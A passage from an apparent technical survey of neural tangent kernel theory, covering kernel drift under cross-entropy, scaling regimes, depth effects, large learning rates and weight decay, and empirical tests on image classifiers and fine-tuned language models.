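1. Suppose every entry of $K_t(X,X)$ stays within $\lambda_0/(2n^2)$ of its limit for all time. The n² differences add up to at most $\lambda_0/2$, so the smallest eigenvalue never falls below $\lambda_0/2$.
2. The loss then goes to zero. If it levelled off at a positive value, $\|u\|$ would stay above some positive number, and the loss would keep falling at a fixed rate until it became negative.
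3. The outputs at the training inputs therefore grow without limit. Each output is a sum of m terms, one for each neuron in the last hidden layer, and each term is the neuron's signal times its output weight. For the sum to be unbounded, some neuron must have an unbounded signal, or an unbounded output weight while it is active.
4. Both of these appear squared in $K_t(x_i,x_i)$. The signal is the derivative of the output with respect to the output weight, and the output weight is, up to a factor $\sqrt{2/m}$, the derivative with respect to the neuron's bias. The kernel is therefore unbounded, which contradicts step 1.

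So for any starting weights and any finite width, there are two inputs for which

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\big|K_t(x,x')-K^{NT}(x,x')\big|\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_0}{2n^2}.$$

Yu and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks with a bias in every hidden layer, which step 4 uses, and for residual networks.

With 1,000 examples and $\lambda_0=0.05$, the bound is only $2.5\times10^{-8}$. Bounding the operator norm by n times the largest entry, as before, improves it to $\lambda_0/n$, or $5\times10^{-5}$. Neither number would matter much for predictions. But the bound does not shrink with width, so no theorem of the form proved by Li and colleagues can hold for this loss.

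The result is also weaker than the word "divergence" suggests. The contradiction disappears if the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t(X,X)$ falls towards zero, so the kernel might stay bounded and become nearly singular instead. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the kernel goes to infinity, and they give no rate.

In their experiments, it does appear to grow. They trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 on six evenly spaced points on the unit circle, with alternating labels, for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.1. The outputs moved steadily away from zero at all six points, and the kernel between the point (1, 0) and the rest of the circle kept changing. They also trained a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, for 100,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.5, and the three kernel values they tracked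 kept changing too. The kernel was still changing after very long training, but these runs cannot show that it never settles. Each experiment trained a network of only one width, so neither tests how the drift depends on width.

### Why closeness survives for a fixed training time

The kernel still stays close to $K^{NT}$ under cross-entropy loss if we fix the training time and then make the network wide. Li and colleagues' bound on the kernel drift doesn't depend on the loss and only assumes that the weights stay within $m^{1/4}$ of their start. The average cross-entropy loss over the examples starts at ln 2 if the initial output is zero. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for the squared loss then shows that the weights move at most $\sqrt{t\ln2}$ by time t. At a width of 100 million, they therefore stay within the allowed distance until at least t = 14,000.

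The order of the two limits decides the outcome:

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\ \sup_{t\le T}\big|K_t-K^{NT}\big|=0\ \text{ for every fixed }T,\qquad\text{but}\qquad \sup_{t\ge0}\big|K_t-K^{NT}\big|\ge\frac{\lambda_0}{2n^2}\ \text{ for every fixed }m .$$

For the squared loss, the first-exit argument removes this distinction. With cross-entropy, the outputs keep growing indefinitely, but very slowly. For a single training example with a fixed kernel value of 7, the output $f$ satisfies $f+e^f=1+7t$, so it reaches 8.9 at t = 1,000 and 15.8 at t = 1,000,000.

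We can use this to see how late the contradiction in the proof arrives. Adding up the two contributions in step 4 over all neurons and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$K_t(x,x)\;\ge\;\sqrt{\tfrac8m}\;|f_t(x)| .$$

At width 10,000, this inequality allows a kernel value of 7 until the output reaches about 247, which would take until roughly $t=10^{107}$. The kernel can change much earlier than the inequality requires. A rough estimate for smooth networks is that the weights travel a distance of order $\ln t$ and the kernel drifts by order $\ln t/\sqrt m$, so the drift should become noticeable when $\ln t$ is no longer small compared with $\sqrt m$.

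Chizat and colleagues show that a model with a large output scale stays close to its linear approximation up to any fixed time, for any loss with a well-behaved gradient. The constants in this bound can grow exponentially with the training time. A second theorem gives a bound for all $t\ge0$, but it requires a strongly convex loss, one whose curvature stays above a fixed positive number. The squared loss meets this condition, but the cross-entropy loss does not, because its curvature approaches zero as the outputs grow.

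The problem is therefore that the loss has no minimum, and Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) show in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that giving it one solves the problem. One way is label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.1, so the best output for a label of 0.9 is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 instead of infinity. They prove that for smooth activation functions, the network then stays within order $(\ln m)^c/\sqrt m$ of its linear approximation, for some constant c, over all inputs in a bounded region and all $t\ge0$. With several outputs passed through a softmax, the result holds after subtracting the average output from each, because adding the same number to every output doesn't change the probabilities.

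This also resolves an apparent conflict with Liu and colleagues, who found that applying a non-linear function to the output makes the kernel change at every width. Plenk and colleagues count the function that produces the probabilities as part of the loss, so their kernel is that of the outputs before this function is applied. That kernel stays nearly constant even though the kernel of the probabilities changes.

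### Output scale

Chizat and colleagues derive their criterion for lazy training by comparing two effects of a single small step of size η. The loss falls by a relative amount of about $\eta\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2/\mathcal L$. The model's gradient changes by a relative amount of at most $\eta\|\nabla\mathcal L\|\,\|H\|/\|\nabla f\|$, where H is again the Hessian. Training is lazy if the loss falls a lot before the gradient changes much. For the squared loss, $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|$ is about $\|\nabla f\|\,\|f_0(X)-y\|$, and up to a factor of 2 the ratio of the two effects is

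$$\kappa=\|f_0(X)-y\|\,\frac{\|H\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

A small κ guarantees lazy training, but training can also be lazy when κ is large. If the output starts at zero, multiplying the model by a constant α shrinks κ like 1/α. Larger initial weights have the same effect in a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying the weights in each of q layers by a constant c multiplies the output by $c^q$.

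For a network with one hidden layer, we can put a factor α(m) in front of the sum over neurons. By the same count as in the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, the Hessian is of order α(m) and the squared gradient of order $m\,\alpha(m)^2$. A random initial output has size $\sqrt m\,\alpha(m)$. This gives a bound on the expected κ of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}+\frac1{m\,\alpha(m)} .$$

Both terms vanish as the network widens under the neural tangent kernel scaling, $\alpha(m)=1/\sqrt m$, but the second term stays at 1 under the mean-field scaling, $\alpha(m)=1/m$.

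A small network without an activation function shows the difference exactly. Let $f=\alpha\sum_ja_jb_j$ be the output at a single training input with label y. Half of the m neurons start with a = b = 1 and the other half with a = −1 and b = 1, so the output starts at zero. Under gradient flow, the weights of the first half grow to $e^s$ and those of the second half shrink to size $e^{-s}$, for some s that increases during training. The output is $\alpha m\sinh2s$ and the kernel is $2\alpha^2m\cosh2s$. By the time the output has reached the label, the kernel has grown by a factor of

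$$\sqrt{1+\Big(\frac{y}{\alpha m}\Big)^2}.$$

For y = 1 and $\alpha=1/\sqrt m$, this is $\sqrt{1+1/m}$, an increase of 0.005 per cent at width 10,000. For $\alpha=1/m$ it is $\sqrt2$, an increase of 41 per cent at every width. Large labels have the same effect as a small output scale. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt m$, a label of 100 at width 10,000 also gives $\sqrt2$.

In the mean-field scaling, m neurons each contribute with weight 1/m, so each has to move by an amount of order 1 to change the output by order 1. Gradients are also smaller, and training has to run m times faster to compensate. With time rescaled this way, the starting kernel is the same average over random neurons as before and converges to the same limit, so only the bound on the kernel's drift fails. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel changes during training, and a partial differential equation describes how the whole distribution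 of neurons moves.

The maximal update parametrisation, or µP, is the counterpart of the mean-field scaling for deep networks, and the two are equivalent for one hidden layer, according to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025). During training, the input to a hidden layer changes because the layer's own weights change and because the signals from the layer below change. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, explain that µP sets each layer's initial variance and learning rate so that both changes stay the same size at every width. In the lazy scaling, both shrink as the width grows. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the initialisation scale, the learning rate and the width together decide which regime an infinitely wide network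 is in, so width alone does not make training lazy.

Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on inputs in 100 dimensions, with labels produced by a network of three neurons. For wide networks, the test error was high with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling but stayed close to zero with $1/m$. They also forced two widened image classifiers into the lazy regime by multiplying their outputs by $10^7$. On CIFAR-10, the VGG-11 network's test accuracy was 61.7 per cent, compared with 89.7 per cent in ordinary training, and the ResNet's was 56.7 per cent, compared with 91.0 per cent.

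These results probably overstate how much a fixed kernel reduces accuracy. The lazy networks reached only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent on their training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem, where training fits some directions extremely slowly. Part of the gap therefore comes from slow fitting. They also cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4 per cent.

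### Depth that grows with width

The constants in the uniform theorem depend on the number of hidden layers L, which stays fixed while the width m grows. If L and m grow together, the kernel may not converge even at random initialization.

The reason is that random errors multiply from layer to layer. Consider the squared length of the signal in a ReLU layer divided by the squared length in the layer below. This ratio is an average of m independent terms of the form $2\sigma(z)^2$, where z is a standard normal number. Each term has mean 1 and variance 5, since $\mathbb E[4\sigma(z)^4]=6$. The mean square of the ratio is therefore $1+5/m$. After L layers, the mean square of the product is

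$$\Big(1+\frac5m\Big)^L\approx e^{5L/m}.$$

The squared lengths of the sensitivities multiply similarly in the backward pass. Hanin and Nica prove that, for the whole kernel, the mean of $K_0(x,x)^2$ divided by the square of the mean of $K_0(x,x)$ is $e^{5L/m}$ up to constant factors. The fluctuations therefore depend on the ratio $L/m$ rather than on depth or width alone.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, remove the unknown constants. Let depth and width go to infinity with L/m approaching a constant ρ, and keep the input dimension fixed. For the weight scaling used here, the quotient tends to

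$$\frac{e^{5\rho}}{2\rho}\Big(1-\frac{1-e^{-4\rho}}{4\rho}\Big).$$

The table gives the resulting values. The standard deviation is that of $K_0(x,x)$ over random starts, as a multiple of its mean.

| L/m | Hidden layers at width 1,000 | Mean square divided by squared mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 56 | 7.4 |

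Even a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons has fluctuations of about 19 per cent. Seleznova and Kutyniok simulated networks of widths 100, 200 and 500, with 500 random initializations for each network, and found that their formulas described the fluctuations well.

Depth also makes the kernel move during training. Hanin and Nica consider one gradient step on a single example in d dimensions and show that, for a fixed learning rate, the average relative change of $K_0(x,x)$ is of order

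$$\frac{L^2}{m\,d}\,e^{5L/m}.$$

For fixed depth, a single step changes the kernel by a relative amount of order 1/m. If L, m and d all grow in proportion, the relative change stays of order 1. One conjecture is that there is a useful middle regime, with L/m small but not zero, where the network is stable enough to train and the kernel still adapts to the data.

Rescaling the output does not remove the kernel's randomness. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the kernel by α² for every random initialization, so the quotient in the table does not change. A large enough α makes training lazy, but the fixed kernel is then random and differs from $K^{NT}$.

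The size of the initial weights matters. Suppose the entries of each weight matrix have variance $\sigma_w^2/m$ after scaling. For ReLU, the value $\sigma_w^2=2$ used here is the edge of chaos, the boundary between an ordered phase, in which gradients shrink from layer to layer, and a chaotic phase, in which they grow. In the limit of Seleznova and Kutyniok, the kernel's fluctuations and its relative change in the first training step both vanish in the ordered phase. Gradients from the lower layers are almost zero in this phase, so the kernel depends on only a few layers near the output, and few random factors multiply. In the chaotic phase, the relative change in the first step goes to infinity.

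But the ordered phase is a poor solution. As depth increases, the kernel value for two different inputs quickly approaches the value for an input paired with itself, so the kernel barely distinguishes between inputs. The theorem about training also covers only one step on one example. When Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks with L = 20 and m = 300 on MNIST, the kernel changed substantially even in the ordered phase.

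### Very deep networks that are much wider still

If the width m grows much faster than the depth L, then L/m goes to zero and the starting kernel does converge. St-Arnaud and colleagues study this case, in which the limiting kernel loses information about the inputs.

The angle between the signals for two different inputs shrinks to about 3π/r after r layers, so $\kappa_0(u_r)$ is about $1-3/r$. The product of these factors from layer r to layer L is about $(r/L)^3$, so the sum over r in the formula for $K^{NT}$ is about L/4. For an input paired with itself, the sum is L + 1. In a very deep network, the kernel value for any two different inputs of equal length is therefore about a quarter of the value on the diagonal, no matter how similar the inputs are.

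The kernel matrix on the training inputs is still invertible, so kernel regression still fits the labels. But every new input has the same kernel value with every training input, and the prediction becomes

$$K^{NT}(x,X)\,K^{NT}(X,X)^{-1}y\;\to\;\frac{1}{n+3}\sum_{i=1}^ny_i ,$$

which does not depend on x. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that the predictor remains useful if the depth and the stopping time grow suitably with the size of the data set, instead of going to infinity first. Their result holds for arbitrary distinct inputs on a sphere and doesn't need the inputs to come from a distribution with a density.

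They also argue that calling wide networks lazy is too simple, because the last hidden layer moves as a whole even if each neuron barely moves. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers trained on text, this layer moved by a distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, while the largest change in any single neuron was 0.10 and 0.14. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't contradict the uniform theorem. The inner product of two signals is divided by m in the kernel, so it can change during training while its contribution to the kernel drift vanishes. The measurements are also weak evidence about the infinite-width limit, since the largest single-neuron change grew between the two widths, when in theory it should shrink.

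### Large steps

With a fixed kernel, the loss grows when the step size exceeds the earlier limit of 2n divided by the largest kernel eigenvalue. In a finite network, this growth can change the kernel in a way that makes training stable again.

Take the small network $f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_ja_jb_j$ again, now with ordinary gradient descent on a single example with label 0. Its kernel is $K=\frac1m\sum_j(a_j^2+b_j^2)$. One step of size η changes the output and the kernel to

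$$f\Big(1-\eta K+\frac{\eta^2f^2}{m}\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad K+\frac{\eta f^2}{m}\,(\eta K-4).$$

If ηK is below 2, the output shrinks at every step. If ηK is between 2 and 4, the output grows at first. While f is of order 1, the kernel changes only by order 1/m per step. When f² becomes comparable to m, the kernel falls by order 1, because the factor ηK − 4 in the second expression is negative. Once ηK drops below 2, the output can shrink. If ηK starts above 4, the output and the kernel both grow and training diverges.

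For example, let m = 10,000, η = 1, K = 3 and f = 1. The output roughly doubles and changes sign at each step until it reaches −89 after seven steps, and the loss f²/2 rises from 0.5 to about 4,000. Two steps later the output is 6 and the kernel is 0.26. The kernel then settles at about 0.22, less than a tenth of its initial value. A wider network needs only a few more steps to reach this point, because the number of steps grows like ln m. At any width, the kernel has to fall from 3 to below 2 before training can settle.

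Haas and colleagues credit Lewkowycz and colleagues with discovering this mechanism, known as the catapult, in 2020. The order of limits matters here too. If the width goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed, the output never becomes large enough to change the kernel, so training either stays lazy or diverges.

The catapult does not explain the large learning rates used in practice. In the standard parametrisation, the factor $\sqrt{2/m}$ is part of the initial weights, and a single learning rate applies to all layers. In theory, training with the squared loss diverges unless this learning rate shrinks like $1/m$, and the network is then lazy in the limit. Yet Haas and colleagues find that the best learning rate often shrinks only roughly like $1/\sqrt m$. They show that in two-layer linear networks with this parametrisation, the catapult also requires a learning rate of order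 $1/m$.

They attribute this to the loss function. Let the learning rate be of order $m^{-a}$. After one step, the change in the output weights is proportional to the last layer's signals. Multiplying this change by those signals again sums m terms, so the output changes by order $m^{1-a}$, which grows with width if a is below 1. Under the squared loss, a very large output produces a very large residual and an even larger next step. Under cross-entropy, the residual is a difference between two probabilities and never exceeds 1 in size, so the large output does not disrupt the rest of training. The input to a hidden neuron changes by order $m^{1/2-a}$, which stays bounded as long as a is at least 1/2.

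| Learning rate of order $m^{-a}$ | Squared loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| a at least 1 | Stable | Stable |
| a from 1/2 up to 1 | Diverges | Outputs grow with width, training stays stable |
| a below 1/2 | Diverges | Diverges |

At a = 1/2, the hidden layers change by the same amount at every width, so the kernel moves however wide the network is. Unlike the failure that Yu and colleagues prove, this one needs only a fixed number of steps. In experiments with fully connected and GPT networks on images and text, Haas and colleagues found that networks trained with cross-entropy operate in this intermediate regime. They also ruled out the competing explanation that weight changes and signals gradually lose their alignment in wide networks. Over about 2,000 batches of training a Transformer, the alignment hardly depended on width.

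### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty $\frac\beta2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. Without the data term, this penalty shrinks every weight by a factor of $e^{-\beta t}$. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network with L hidden layers by c multiplies the gradient with respect to each weight matrix by $c^L$. The kernel therefore shrinks by a factor of $e^{-2L\beta t}$, except for the constant 1 from the output bias. For two hidden layers and β = 0.01, the earlier kernel value of 7 falls to about 1.8 by t = 50.

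Widening the network does not keep weight decay within the uniform theorem's drift bound. At width 10,000, a hidden weight matrix has Frobenius norm of about 10,000, so shrinking it by one per cent moves it a distance of 100, while the bound allows only $m^{1/4}=10$. The gap widens as m grows. Fitting the data cannot offset this shrinkage while training is lazy, because it moves the weights by a distance that does not grow with width. At first, weight decay mostly rescales the kernel. Later, the weights are small enough for fitting to change them substantially, and the linear approximation around the starting weights no longer describes the network.

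Plenk and colleagues use a penalty of $\frac\beta2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ instead, which pulls the weights towards their starting values. This keeps the kernel nearly constant, even under cross-entropy with certain labels. Gradient flow never increases the total of loss and penalty, so the penalty can never exceed the starting loss $\mathcal L_0$, and

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\mathcal L_0}{\beta}}$$

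for all $t\ge0$. The bound depends on neither the width nor $\lambda_0$, and it needs no first-exit argument. For 100 examples in two classes, a zero initial output and β = 0.1, the weights stay within a distance of 37. With this penalty, Plenk and colleagues prove the same rate as for smoothed labels, again for smooth activation functions. The trained network approaches the solution of a kernel problem that minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on how far the function has moved from the initial output, as measured by $K^{NT}$.

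## What measurements on finite networks show

The uniform theorem requires widths far beyond those of any network in use, so only experiments can show whether the kernel description works at ordinary widths. Papers on this question often merge three separate claims:

- The kernel is nearly constant, meaning that $K_t$ stays close to $K_0$ throughout training.
- The trained network makes the same predictions as regression with its own starting kernel $K_0$. For squared loss and a zero initial output, this is the same as matching its linear approximation around the starting weights.
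- The trained network makes the same predictions as regression with $K^{NT}$.

A network matches regression with $K_0$ if its kernel stays constant during training, but it can also match if the kernel changes. For example, if training doubled every kernel value, regression without regularisation would give the same predictions, because the factor of 2 cancels in $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$. Matching regression with $K^{NT}$ also requires $K_0$ to be close to $K^{NT}$. A very deep network with a large output scale does not meet this requirement, because its kernel stays constant during training but varies with the random initialisation.

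Papers do not always distinguish between two constant kernels, the network's own starting kernel and $K^{NT}$, although the two coincide only in the infinite-width limit. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) calls both "NTK". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, restate the uniform theorem of Lai and colleagues with the starting kernel in place of $K^{NT}$.

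### Wide networks on small tasks

The earliest evidence is favourable. Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks at each of two widths, 50 and 1,000, on four points of the unit circle, with squared loss and 1,000 gradient steps. The initial output is random, so the infinite-width theory predicts a normal distribution for the trained output at each point of the circle. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs were close to those predicted, even at width 50. However, Jacot and colleagues estimated the limiting kernels from a network of width 10,000, so the predicted distribution was also approximate.

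*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) measures how the kernel's drift during training depends on the width $m$. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images with squared loss, and recorded the relative change of the kernel matrix in Frobenius norm. Their theorem bounds both this change and the gap between the network and its linear approximation by order $1/\sqrt m$. The measured change in the kernel fell faster, at close to $1/m$. They also found that networks of practical size agreed well with their linear approximations for several architectures and optimisers.

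The measured drift falls as $1/m$, which matches the rate that Huang and Yau later proved for smooth networks and is much faster than the uniform rate proven for ReLU networks. Between widths 100 and 10,000, a drift of order $1/m$ falls by a factor of 100 and one of order $1/\sqrt m$ by a factor of 10, while the bound $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$ falls only from 1.46 to 1.41. The measurements suggest that the uniform bound is very loose, though 128 images can't confirm a statement about all pairs of inputs.

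### Image classifiers in ordinary training

The agreement is weaker for networks trained to perform well. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) reports a large comparison in which kernel methods predicted better than finite fully connected networks but worse than finite convolutional ones. Both results are evidence against a close match, since a network that agreed with its kernel would have the same error.

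They also found that weight decay and large learning rates destroy the match between finite and infinite networks, as the mechanisms described earlier would suggest. Finite networks behave more like infinite ones after centring, which subtracts the random initial output, and after ensembling, which averages the outputs of many networks. Some of the mismatch for a single network therefore comes from its random initialization rather than from changes in its kernel during training.

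Agreement with the wide-network theory also depends on architecture. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) compares kernels before and after training in several networks and finds that ResNets do not follow the theory. This is partly because their skip connections interact with batch normalisation, which rescales signals using the other examples in a batch.

In *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues tracked when the kernel changes during ordinary training of image classifiers. It changed rapidly during the first few epochs, then more slowly, at a steady rate. They also froze the kernel at different points in training and tested how well it performed as a fixed kernel. Within three or four epochs, it outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of three. After 15 to 45 per cent of the training time, it performed as well as the fully trained network. In these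 experiments, then, a kernel method came close to the trained network only when it used a kernel that training had already adapted to the data.

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how test error falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows. In several realistic settings, the error fell with a larger exponent for finite networks than for regression with either $K_0$ or $K^{NT}$. A difference in exponents matters more than a fixed gap in accuracy because the ratio between the errors grows with $n$. If one error falls like $n^{-0.5}$ and the other like $n^{-0.25}$, their ratio grows by a factor of 1.8 for every tenfold increase in $n$. Training the kernel first on a fixed number of examples did not close the gap in exponents. They also found that the kernel kept changing through most of training.

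This is consistent with the uniform theorem, which applies to a fixed data set as the width increases. The required width grows with the number of training examples n, so adding data at a fixed width takes a network further from the theorem's conditions.

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) also reports early change in the kernel, measured on ten training points while a vision transformer trains for 800 epochs. The kernel's distance to a reference kernel, which the paper calls the canonical kernel, falls sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stays near zero. From epoch 219 onwards, the ten-by-ten kernel matrix looks the same at every checkpoint.

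This confirms, as the paper says, that the kernel stabilises quickly, but it is not evidence of lazy training. In a lazy network the kernel starts close to its final value, whereas here the distance to the reference is large at first. A fixed kernel might describe the later epochs well, but it would have to be the kernel from epoch 50 or later, not $K_0$ or $K^{NT}$.

### The 2025 objection to the equivalence theorem

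In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (January 2025), Liu, Tai and colleagues argued that the equivalence between trained networks and kernel regression "does not hold well in practice". They challenged the pointwise theorem of Arora and colleagues for fully trained networks.

They generated 1,000 inputs in 15 dimensions and drew noiseless labels from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the neural tangent kernel for one hidden layer. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002 to train networks with one or two hidden layers of width 10,000. They trained on two thirds of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The table gives the average root mean squared test error.

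| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Regression with the neural tangent kernel | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Regression with the Gaussian process kernel of an untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

Liu, Tai and colleagues conclude from these numbers that the networks' errors are about three times those of kernel regression. They also conclude that adding a layer reduces the network's error by 7 per cent but hardly changes the kernel's, and that a kernel describing untrained networks does as well as the neural tangent kernel. They think this last result should be impossible if the equivalence holds.

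The first observation is a real discrepancy between the network and kernel regression. Regression with the kernel that generated the labels is the best possible predictor for such data, but a network equivalent to it would predict equally well.

The experiment does not show where the discrepancy comes from. Liu, Tai and colleagues report neither the kernel drift nor the training loss, and the networks may not have finished training. If the experiment uses the scaling that the theorem assumes, and each update uses 32 of the 667 training examples, then 3,000 epochs correspond to a training time of about t = 125. At that time, more than a third of the initial residual remains in each direction where the kernel matrix has an eigenvalue below about 5. Most of the 667 directions have eigenvalues that small for the kernel in this experiment.

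The two depths are also hard to compare because the network with two hidden layers trained for 6,000 epochs, twice as many as the other network. The longer training alone could explain its lower error.

Regression with the Gaussian process kernel does learn from the labels, so the third conclusion rests on a misunderstanding. It corresponds to training only the output weights of a very wide network and leaving the other layers at their random values. On some data, the Gaussian process kernel and the neural tangent kernel give similar predictions, and Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that the Gaussian process kernel often predicts better. Comparing the two kernels with each other cannot show whether a network matches either one.

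None of this contradicts the uniform theorem, because a width of 10,000 is far below what the theorem requires and an experiment at a single width can't refute a statement about the limit. The objection does apply to anyone who substitutes $K^{NT}$ regression for a network of width 10,000 without checking that the two agree. To find the cause of the mismatch, one would have to vary the width, train until the loss is close to zero, and compare the network with regression using $K_0$ as well as $K^{NT}$.

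### Fine-tuning of language models

Fine-tuning continues training a model that has already learned from a large body of text, usually with much less data. The starting weights are no longer random, so there is no reason to expect the starting kernel to be close to $K^{NT}$. In lazy fine-tuning, the kernel stays close to $K_0$, now computed at the pretrained weights, and the linear approximation around those weights describes the fine-tuned model.

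In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) made the first detailed case that fine-tuning a language model can behave like a kernel method. They extended the infinite-width analysis to pretrained starting weights and gave conditions under which this happens. One condition is a suitable prompt, which turns the task into predicting a missing word, as in pretraining. In tests on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning with prompts often behaved like a kernel method, but not always, as Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*.

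The idea has since gained acceptance. The overview *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites this work as evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear, though it calls linearised networks unrealistic in other respects. The results of the newer tests are more mixed.

#### Does the kernel keep its direction?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured the kernels of four language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used the cosine similarity

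$$\cos(K_t,K_0)=\frac{\langle K_t,K_0\rangle_F}{\|K_t\|_F\,\|K_0\|_F},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It equals 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

They fine-tuned two of the models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. Over ten epochs the similarity was mostly above 0.99, and each model's lowest average over three runs was about 0.98. Training all the weights on the financial task changed the kernel more, with a similarity after ten epochs of 0.985 for Qwen3-8B and 0.996 for Llama3-8B-Instruct. In 50-epoch LoRA runs with the Llama model, the similarity stayed near 0.998 at every learning rate where training did not diverge.

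The measure ignores changes in the kernel's size. Wang and colleagues justify this with a theorem showing that growth of the whole kernel only speeds up training, as Jacot and colleagues said of inflation. If the similarity never falls below 1 − ε, training follows the fixed kernel $K_0$ with time rescaled, plus an extra term of relative size at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/(1-\varepsilon)$. Even a similarity close to 1 allows a sizeable extra term, up to 14 per cent for a similarity of 0.99 and 18 per cent for 0.985. The theorem bounds the error in the speed of training at each moment, and these errors can add up.

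A high similarity can also hide important changes. Kernel matrices often have a large component that is nearly the same for all pairs of inputs. Suppose this component accounts for 99 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm. If training replaced the rest with an unrelated matrix with the same norm, the similarity would still be about 0.99, even though the part that distinguishes the inputs had completely changed. Subtracting the common component before comparing the matrices would avoid this problem.

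Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, used the same measure on LLaMA 3-8B. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no group of weights moved by more than 1.1 per cent of its starting norm, and the similarity was between 0.95 and 0.99. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97. Even after the best rescaling, a similarity of 0.92 leaves a relative difference of 39 per cent between the matrices.

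Nearly all of this change came in the first of four epochs, as in the image classifiers. But the kernels compared here appear to be inner products of hidden states, not of parameter gradients. If so, the comparisons show that the model's internal representation is fairly stable, which is related to a constant tangent kernel but weaker. Kowsher and Chen say that their results do not establish exact laziness.

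#### Does the linear approximation predict the model?

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the predictions themselves, which is more direct. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA and cross-entropy loss, and added the same penalty on distance from the starting weights as Plenk and colleagues, with strength λ. They then compared the fine-tuned model with a linearised model using the KL divergence, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities that two models assign and is zero if the models agree exactly.

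Without the penalty, the divergence was 0.21 on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, and 0.54 on SST-2, a test of judging whether a film review is positive. With the strongest penalty, λ = 50, it fell to 0.11 and 0.32, but accuracy fell too, from 79.7 to 74.6 per cent on CoLA and from 91.6 to 89.3 per cent on SST-2. Moderate penalties did not reduce accuracy, but on SST-2 they did not reduce the divergence either. It was 0.55 at λ = 1 and 0.58 at λ = 0.1.

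The improvement is much smaller than the usual explanation predicts. On SST-2, the strongest penalty reduced the distance the weights moved by a factor of 8.6, from 2.52 to 0.29. The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of that distance, so it should have fallen by a factor of about 74. The measured gap between the outputs of the real and linearised models fell by a factor of only 1.6. One possible reason is that the linearised model has its own weights, which can end up different from the real model's. Staying close to the pretrained weights therefore doesn't guarantee close agreement with linearised training.

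In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid this complication by using the same weights for both models. They expand the network's outputs around the pretrained weights and evaluate the expansion at the weights that fine-tuning reached. They compare supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. Their last column gives the share of weights that fine-tuning left unchanged.

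| Fine-tuned model | Training | KL divergence from linear approximation | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement, mathematics | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement, mathematics | 0.042 | 79.9% |
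| Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement, mathematics | 0.052 | 79.3% |

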